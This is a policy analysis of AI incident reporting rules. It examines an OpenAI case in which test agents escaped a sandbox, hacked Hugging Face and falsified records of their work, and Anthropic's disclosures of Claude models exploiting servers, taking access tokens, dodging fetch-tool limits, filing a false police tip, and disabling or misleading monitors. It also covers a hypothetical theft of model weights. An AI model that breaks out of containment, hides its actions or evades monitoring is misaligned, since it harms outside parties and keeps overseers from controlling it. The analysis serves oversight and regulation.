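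The reviewers and OpenAI agreed that the review would cover seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, including whether the agents had taken active steps to conceal their actions. The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also left out whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. Those last two questions bear directly on catastrophic risk, so the review could not resolve that part of the legal analysis.

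OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The reviewers say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

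The records were so long that the reviewers, who spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The reviewers found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. These weaknesses make the 7% estimate uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on the basic finding that agents falsified records, because the reviewers describe specific examples and OpenAI acknowledges similar attempts.

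### New York's December 2025 text

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would probably have covered the intrusion, but New York had replaced that version by July.

Two of the older text's categories fit the facts. The first covered a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit specific software in a specific way, and they attacked another company instead. The second covered the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The sandbox failed to contain the agents, and monitoring didn't reveal the attack until nearly a week after it ended. The category for stolen or escaped weights wouldn't have applied, because the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers even though the agents reached the internet.

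An event in either category also had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This resembled California's requirement for increased catastrophic risk but was somewhat easier to meet, because the increase didn't have to be material. Under the older text, critical harm could come from serious crimes by a model acting on its own, among other things, and the agents' attack would probably have been a crime if people had carried it out. OpenAI described the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that abilities seen in tests carried over to real-world settings.

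A company could still have argued that a break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence about harm on the scale the older text required. But that text did not require deception, so it avoided most of the difficulties in the California analysis.

### The European code and the deadlines

The intrusion fits the European code more easily than the hypothetical theft does. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks, and the models clearly caused this one, so their "involvement" isn't in doubt. The intrusion also has an identifiable victim, Hugging Face.

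The objections based on the AI Act remain. The intrusion killed nobody and probably didn't seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI could dispute whether stolen code and credentials amount to serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. It could also argue that the act doesn't apply to a research model it never intended to put on the market. That argument would cover about 95% of the agents, but not the ones that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their part in the attack was small but not trivial, since OpenAI's report describes them running code on Hugging Face's systems and copying private data.

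OpenAI linked its tests to the intrusion on 20 July. If each law had required a report, and its reporting period had started that day, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Period | Deadline | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | In force, but the state considers the incident below the threshold |
| New York's December 2025 text | 72 hours | 23 July | Repealed |
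| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Five days | 25 July | Applied to signatories, but the Commission could not enforce the act's duties until 2 August |

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all three deadlines. Although the announcement wasn't a report to an authority, it meant that a prompt report about the Hugging Face intrusion would have given regulators little advance notice.

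An earlier report could have been more useful. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that the internal software service had been compromised at administrator level. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on 8 July and a five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the compromise of Hugging Face began on 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the compromise ended.

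Probably none of the three rules would have required a report on 5 July. Under the December text, OpenAI would have needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it had evidence only of a compromised internal server. Under the code, an attack by models on their developer's own systems could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the company could dispute that it was serious. Under California's act, the incident would have had to involve both deception and increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's responders had not yet recognised how far the agents were working together.

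An early report would not necessarily have prevented the attack either. OpenAI had already taken the service offline and fixed some of its flaws. But an authority that knew about the compromise could have asked why the company planned to resume the tests two days later, and what would happen if the agents found another way out.

### Investigations and the lawsuit

State attorneys general used their general legal powers instead of the reporting law. In early August, a group of 15 led by Iowa's attorney general told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined the coalition (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a separate subpoena.

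California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents, so it is a much stronger tool than an incident report with four fields. But an attorney general has to know about an incident before serving one, and this incident was already public because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed it.

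Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers this conduct a public nuisance and OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

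Those claims don't depend on whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident, so the state can tell OpenAI that it didn't have to report the intrusion and still sue over it without contradicting itself. The warning signs are likely to matter more in court than they did under the reporting law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own account of May and June gives that claim some support.

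OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

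A later discovery mentioned in the complaint may fit California's deception category better than the intrusion does. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would be less likely to apply to internal use, and the agents interfered with monitoring that actually existed. The state would still have to show that they did so deceptively and that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

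OpenAI's technical report describes the company's contacts with Hugging Face and other affected companies in detail but doesn't mention the notice it gave the EU's AI Office. The date of that notice isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it arrived by 25 July.

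## Stolen model weights

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because their weights were still on its own computers. A developer can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computers, and may never learn what people do with it.

### Why harm fields suit a stolen copy badly

The harm fields of a report on stolen model weights may stay empty for years, whereas after most accidents it becomes clear within days who is hurt and how badly. The thieves can easily copy the files and pass them on, so the developer would have to find every copy to undo the theft. Closing a customer's account, the usual response to misuse, does not affect someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

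The stolen model may also behave differently from the developer's own version. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen users' requests, are separate programs, so the thieves can run the model without them. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can remove these. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes a similar problem with models whose developers publish the weights. A severity rating based on how the developer's version behaves could therefore be too low.

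Who is eventually harmed depends on who ends up with the stolen copy. A thief might sell it to a criminal group that uses it two years later against a company that didn't exist at the time of the theft. The extra danger probably shrinks over time, because freely downloadable models keep improving and criminals have less reason to want an old stolen one. The first months therefore matter most, but that is when the developer can report the least about harm.

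### Leaks and unauthorised access since 2023

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The best-known leaks involved smaller models that their developers had already shared with outsiders.

In February 2023, Meta began offering its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. A week later, on 3 March, someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to download the weights. Copies spread quickly, and Meta had no way to retrieve them. Meta trained the largest version with less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in the state laws.

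In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He also said the copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model.

In the most serious reported case of unauthorised access since then, people used a model, but there is no sign that anyone copied its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic says is powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. They got in on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating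 a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Someone who worked for a contractor appears to have been involved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity purposes.

People can send requests to a model running on a company's computers without having its weights, and the company can cut them off. California's weights category probably wouldn't cover this kind of access, even if it led to an injury. New York's December 2025 text had a separate category for unauthorised use of a frontier model, but the state repealed that text less than a month before Bloomberg's report.

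Other breaches exposed information about models. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of its technology, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*.

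Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by training their own models on its answers. This is called distillation. According to MeriTalk, three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had used it to extract billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. A developer can respond to distillation by blocking accounts or limiting requests, but neither stops someone who already has the weights. If a reporting form had only one box for "model theft", readers couldn't tell which of the two had happened.

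The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may not notice a theft, California doesn't require a report until someone is injured, and reports to the EU's AI Office are confidential. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that models become more tempting targets as they grow more capable and expensive. They also find that compressing the weights makes them easier to sneak out of a data centre, so the amount of data that left a network can be a poor guide to how much of the model the thieves have.

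### The invented theft, from day 0 to day 215

Suppose the company from the earlier example discovers on a Monday, day 0, that about a terabyte of its newest model's weights left its network over the weekend. The company has signed the EU code, and its own tests showed that the model is very good at finding flaws in software that controls industrial machinery. For comparison, also suppose that New York's December 2025 text is still in force.

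Nothing else happens until day 170, when a cyberattack on a food factory opens a steam valve and severely burns a worker. Nobody connects the attack to the theft. On day 200, police seize a server the attackers used, find a copy of the weights on it and call the company.

| Day | Event | California's SB 53 | New York's December 2025 text | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company discovers the theft | No duty to report | 72-hour period starts, if the theft is evidence of increased risk | Five-day period starts |
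| 3 | | | Report due | |
| 5 | | | | Initial report due |
| 33 | | | | First update due, then one at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident |
| 170 | Cyberattack burns a worker | No known link, so no report | | |
| 200 | Police trace the attack to the stolen copy | 15-day period starts | One injury is far below "critical harm" | 15-day period for serious harm to health starts |
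| 215 | | Report due | | Report on the injury due |

California would learn about the theft up to 215 days after the company did, and 210 days after the AI Office did. The 24-hour rule for imminent risks could require an earlier report if the attackers still threatened other people. Under the current New York and Illinois laws, the report would be due on day 203, still too late to help the worker.

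Under the December text, the company would have struggled to deny an increased risk of critical harm on day 0, given its own test results. A company without such results might not have reported until day 200, when the police provided the missing evidence by tracing the day 170 injury to the stolen copy. The report would have gone to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to National Law Review.

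The EU timeline depends on when the company considers the theft resolved. If it treats the theft as unresolved while the copy is missing, it will have sent at least six updates by day 200. If it declares the theft resolved on day 30, the final report is due by day 90, and the AI Office may hear nothing more until after the police call. The EU timeline also applies only if the code's broader reading of "serious incident" is right. On the narrower reading, the company would have had no duty to report before day 200.

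### Proving that the stolen copy caused the injury

The police in this example were lucky. Real investigators would first have to establish that the attackers used an AI model at all, which may not be clear from a damaged valve and some server logs. They would then have to identify the model. The attackers could have renamed it or trained it further, and the harmful code it wrote might look like code from any other model. A watermark like the one Mistral used would help if it survived the changes and someone thought to look for it.

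Showing that the model made a difference is even harder. By day 170, a freely available model might have found the same flaw, and a skilled attacker might have found it without AI. California's act covers exfiltration that "results in" an injury, but doesn't specify whether the injury must have been impossible without the stolen copy. The company could also argue that the attackers' decision caused the injury. A court might well reject that argument, because it would exclude almost every harmful use of a stolen model from the act, but the company's lawyers could raise it in good faith when deciding whether to report.

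The EU code makes this step easier, because a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough.

An early report would also make the link easier to prove. If investigators at the factory knew that thieves had taken a model that was good at attacking industrial software, they would have a reason to look for it. In California, they might not know about the theft, because no report would be due yet.

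### What cybersecurity rules ask

Cybersecurity rules avoid much of this problem because they treat unauthorised access as an incident in itself. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An organisation must report an incident that has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

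NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a sector, but some might be covered as cloud service providers. Under a 2024 Commission regulation, an incident at a cloud provider, data centre or certain other digital businesses is significant if it could lead to the exfiltration of the company's own trade secrets. A developer covered by that rule would almost certainly have to report the hypothetical theft. A cloud company that only stored the weights for the developer might not, because the trade secrets belong to the developer.

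In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require many companies to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The draft isn't public (the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2026), so it is unclear which AI developers it will cover. Large developers could well be included, because information technology is one of the critical infrastructure sectors.

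The 2022 act already specifies much of what a report must contain, including the categories of information that an unauthorised person accessed or acquired, or probably did. The OECD form lacks almost exactly this item, which has a clear answer on day 0 even though nobody is hurt.

Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, but a developer could report voluntarily. Mascellino describes a CISA form, released in November 2026, on which organizations indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form also uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a common framework for describing what attackers do.

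A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule adopted in 2023 to inform investors requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or "reasonably likely" impact on the company. The theft of a developer's most valuable model would probably be material, but the rule doesn't cover privately held developers. A public company could also describe the effect on its profits without mentioning the danger to anyone else.

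More rules also mean more reports about the same event. Businesses have asked for CIRCIA to fit better with other reporting duties, and an AI developer could have especially many. California's act partly addresses this. According to AGORA's copy, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, since Congress wrote it for cyberattacks in general.

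### Fields worth borrowing

Several items from these rules would make a report about stolen weights more useful.

| Field | Source | Use after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of information accessed or taken | CIRCIA | Separates weights from documents, source code and customer data |
| Estimated dates of the unauthorised access | CIRCIA | Shows how long the thieves may have had the copy before the company noticed |
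| Type of attack, including insider threats | CISA's form | Shows whether the weakness was in software or in who had access |
| Indicators of compromise (technical traces of the attack) | NIS2 | Lets other developers check their own systems |
| Possible effects in other countries | NIS2 | Tells the authority whom else to alert |
| Likely impact as well as actual impact | NIS2 and securities rules | Gives potential harm a place of its own |

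The insider option is particularly important because the Mistral leak came through a customer's employee and the Mythos access apparently involved someone at a contractor. The EU code's definition of insider threats, on the Future of Life Institute's page, is broader than most because it also covers accidental leaks and models that exfiltrate their own weights. A form could therefore use it for every theft or leak from inside.

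An AI incident form would need a separate question, missing from cybersecurity forms, about whether the thief can run the stolen model. Anyone who steals a customer list can read it immediately, but someone who steals weights may have only part of the model, an encrypted copy without the key, or no software to run it. Under "likely impact", the form should also cover effects on people outside the company, since a securities filing may cover only the company's own losses.

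### The case against wide disclosure

A detailed public report could help other thieves. If several developers use the same storage software, an account of how attackers got past it at one company would show how to attack the others. An announcement would also alert the thieves that the company had noticed the theft, and let other criminals know there is a copy to buy.

A full account of the theft might also reveal trade secrets, such as how large the model is, how the developer stores it and which parts of the network hold its most valuable research. Companies worry about lawsuits and their reputation too. A company that expects its report to become public has a reason to write as little as possible, and perhaps to investigate less thoroughly.

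These are good arguments against publishing the details, but they are much weaker against telling an authority in confidence. California's act requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports to other parts of government. The EU code relies on the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. The securities rule is the least suitable model because it is meant to inform the public, although it lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The US Attorney General can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

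Confidential reports also carry some risk, because an agency that collects accounts of how thieves stole from AI companies becomes a target itself. California's act explicitly limits access to reports about internal use to staff who need to know, but it has no equally explicit limit for reports about the theft of a released model. An agency could reduce the risk by keeping the technical traces of thefts in a separate, better-protected system.

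Complete secrecy would defeat the purpose of early reporting. In the hypothetical theft, an authority could have warned factories in the first week to isolate and update their control systems, without naming the developer or describing how the thieves got in.

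## Anthropic's report of unintended model actions

A theft clearly wrongs the developer. It is harder to classify an event in which the developer's own model gets around a restriction or misleads the people supervising it, especially if nobody is hurt. Anthropic published a collection of such cases on 9 October 2026.

### Four categories of behaviour

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the company's Claude models. It is part of an effort to disclose unwanted behaviour more often than the company does in its risk reports, which appear every three to six months. Anthropic groups the behaviour into four categories:

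- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the model's tool for fetching pages

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises several examples. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

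Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is often useful, such as when a link is broken and the model looks for another copy of the document. It becomes a problem when somebody put the obstacle there on purpose.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in four earlier incidents, when Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

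Anthropic's count of those four incidents depended on which transcripts it searched. The company explains in its September assessment that it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of a model's work, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the company found no other incident as severe.

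### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The best-documented case in the October report involved Claude Haiku 4.5. In an automated test, the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

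According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

The police department dated the tip to 18 July at 11:27 p.m. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to press reports, or 8 October, according to Anthropic. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it before then. The police found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

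The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. It saw no sign of a breach of its systems but objected that the model had presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". It added that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

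Only a spam filter seems to have kept the tip from causing harm. If an investigator had followed it up, the investigation could have lost time or turned towards an innocent person. As it was, there would have been almost nothing to enter on a harm-based form.

The delay was longer than two months. If Anthropic told the police on 7 October, it did so 81 days after the submission, and it didn't know about the submission for the first 72 of those days. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference. Even a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 1 October, only six days earlier.

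Anthropic had already acknowledged a weakness that may explain the slow discovery. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, it conceded that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Faster detection is possible, as in an OpenAI case linked from Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), where monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

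After finding the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its own tests. This is encouraging, although the company already knew what those cases looked like.

### Bypass, concealment and human error

A form with one box for "safety control compromised" would combine three different problems. A model may break a restriction openly. It may conceal what it has done, whether or not it broke a restriction. Or a control may fail because a person configured it badly, ignored an alert or forgot to switch it on. These problems need different remedies, since training the model better won't fix human errors like these.

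METR already separates bypass from concealment. In its June progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents on two axes, overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits) and deceptiveness.

Mythos 5 overreached when it used the state agency's token, but nothing in the published description suggests that it hid what it did. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, falsified some records of their own work during the episode that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A model can also conceal what it did without bypassing any controls. For example, a model with permission to run a set of safety tests could skip half of them and report that all of them passed. It would have stayed within its limits, but its developer would wrongly believe that every test had been run and passed.

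Human error played a large part in the problems Anthropic disclosed in July. A test environment built by an outside partner was mistakenly open to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. In a separate training problem, human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real version of the missing pathogen filter discussed earlier. This was the failure with the most obvious potential for harm, yet it involved no misconduct by a model. The danger depended on what contractors typed into the chats.

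Many incidents have more than one cause. In July, Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. If a reporting form had allowed only one cause, the company would have had to choose between the open connection and what the models did with it.

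The police tip is also hard to classify because Haiku 4.5 made a false statement to an outsider but doesn't appear to have broken an explicit instruction or hidden anything from Anthropic. The case doesn't fit under "bypassed safety control" either, because people had mistakenly left a gap in the instructions and there was no control to bypass.

### Applying the deception category

Probably none of the October cases fell under the state laws' deception category, which covers only cases where a frontier model deceives its own developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

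The police tip may not meet the first requirement for a reportable incident, because Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, inexpensive models, may not be a frontier model. Anthropic knows how much computing it used to train the model, but the police couldn't have worked that out from a tip form. Even if the model used enough computing to qualify, it misled the police rather than Anthropic, it didn't subvert any monitoring, and one false tip is poor evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives.

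The Mythos models are much more likely to pass the size threshold, but most of the restrictions they got around belonged to organizations other than Anthropic. The university was responsible for securing its own server, and the state agency set the fee for its data. Getting past those restrictions may have been wrong, and possibly unlawful if a person had done it, without subverting Anthropic's controls.

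The address-shortening cases come closer, because the fetch tool was part of Claude's own setup. Whether they involved deception depends on what the tool restricted. If it blocked certain websites, a shortened address would disguise a forbidden destination. If it only rejected long addresses, shortening one would be a workaround that hid nothing important. Either way, a case would be reportable only if the company also saw a materially increased catastrophic risk in it.

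The most serious of the earlier incidents fits the category better on risk. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a real security company's database. This is strong evidence that the model can attack outside systems without human direction. But the people the model deceived were the repository's operators and users, so the incident still fits the category badly.

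The exclusion for evaluations matters less in these cases than it might seem. The test that produced the police tip was meant to generate tasks on web pages, not to provoke deception. The cybersecurity tests, like OpenAI's, measured hacking ability. The statistics project was internal use, not an evaluation.

The exclusion would apply more clearly to the follow-up experiments, in which Anthropic rebuilt part of the PyPI scenario to see whether its models would misbehave again. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Deception in a test like this would not be reportable, because the test is meant to provoke misbehaviour. A company could still use the results to interpret the original incident, and they may be its best evidence on whether the risk has increased.

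Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If a model deceived the institute's staff in such a test, the category might not apply, because the institute isn't the developer.

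The definition requires deception by a model, so control failures caused by human error can never meet it, however dangerous they are. The deception category covers neither the police tip nor the 133 million unfiltered chats, though the chats could have exposed the public to more danger than the tip did.

### What METR could check

Almost everything public about the October cases comes from Anthropic. The police tip is an exception, because the department found the submission in its own records and named the website. Outsiders can't easily seek similar confirmation from the organisations that Anthropic didn't name. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it highlighted the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

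METR had examined a related set of claims. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, was low, and that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

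Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions but couldn't check that evidence against the underlying transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

The reviewers saw examples that were missing from the published version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic redacted one incident that Claude, when it reviewed the document, judged important and publishable in some form. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one.

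Wider access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. An authority that receives confidential incident reports wouldn't face the same limit if it could ask for the underlying records.

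METR has also agreed to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents independently. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. That should let METR test the company's explanations much more directly than the August review did.

### Why intent is hard to record

Anthropic thinks that with the police tip, Claude was probably producing example content and wasn't "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". That is plausible, since the model had nothing obvious to gain from the lie. But Anthropic says its view may change with further analysis, and it has already had to withdraw a similar explanation.

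On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this on Claude's repeated statements in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. On 9 September, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based solely on the model's own statements. The 41 days between the two statements are longer than any deadline for an initial report in the state laws or the European code. A developer required to state the model's intent in its first report would probably have given the wrong answer in good faith.

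In its later analysis, Anthropic edited the evidence in the original transcript and reran Mythos 5 from several points in it. Making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. The model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

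Training can also make the chain of thought less reliable. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Investigators who rely on the chain of thought therefore need to know how the developer trained the model.

### Observable signs of deception

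A report could instead record facts that investigators can check without first settling what the model intended. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly looks for concrete acts such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript.

| Observable fact | Example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A record differs from what the model did | False entries by OpenAI's agents | Whether the difference was deliberate or an error |
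| The model made a false statement to its developer or someone else | Haiku 4.5's invented sighting | Whether the model was pursuing a goal |
| The model hid or mislabelled a change | A hidden code change | Whether it was trying to avoid review |
| Answers or conduct changed when the model was told that nobody was watching | Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm | Whether the wording of the question caused the change |
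| A monitor missed harmful conduct because of what the model wrote | Mythos 5's claims about a simulation | Whether the model was writing for the monitor |

The Mythos 5 monitoring result shows why effects and motives need separate entries. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its earlier incidents. They would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so this may not have been deception in the legal sense, but an authority would still want to know that the monitors would have failed.

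Models make false statements all the time, so a form that ignored intent would fill up with invented citations and wrong dates. The form could avoid most of this by asking only about false statements that concern the model's own actions or that reach someone responsible for supervising it. An agent's claim to have run a test it skipped would qualify. The police tip would not, so the form would need a separate place for false statements to outsiders.

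Establishing these facts also requires trustworthy records. Rein observes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But logs are much less useful if the model can alter them. Rein recommends treating a potentially hostile model's outputs as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. An incident report should therefore give the source of each record and note whether the model could have changed it.

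## Proposals to require reports before anyone is hurt

Good evidence about a model's behaviour helps authorities only if someone reports it to them, and the state laws probably did not require developers to report any of Anthropic's October cases. In 2026, researchers, OpenAI and the California government proposed requiring reports in more situations. Some of these proposals would cover a model that breaks out of a test but not the theft of a model's weights.

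### The April 2026 escalation framework

The most detailed proposal comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They began with 27 features of incidents that might matter, taken from AI laws, incident databases and older schemes in fields such as public health and finance. They reduced these to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
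|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leave without authorisation, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate, even without harm |
| 4. Pattern | Do earlier incidents within a set period share the root cause? | If so, assess them together |
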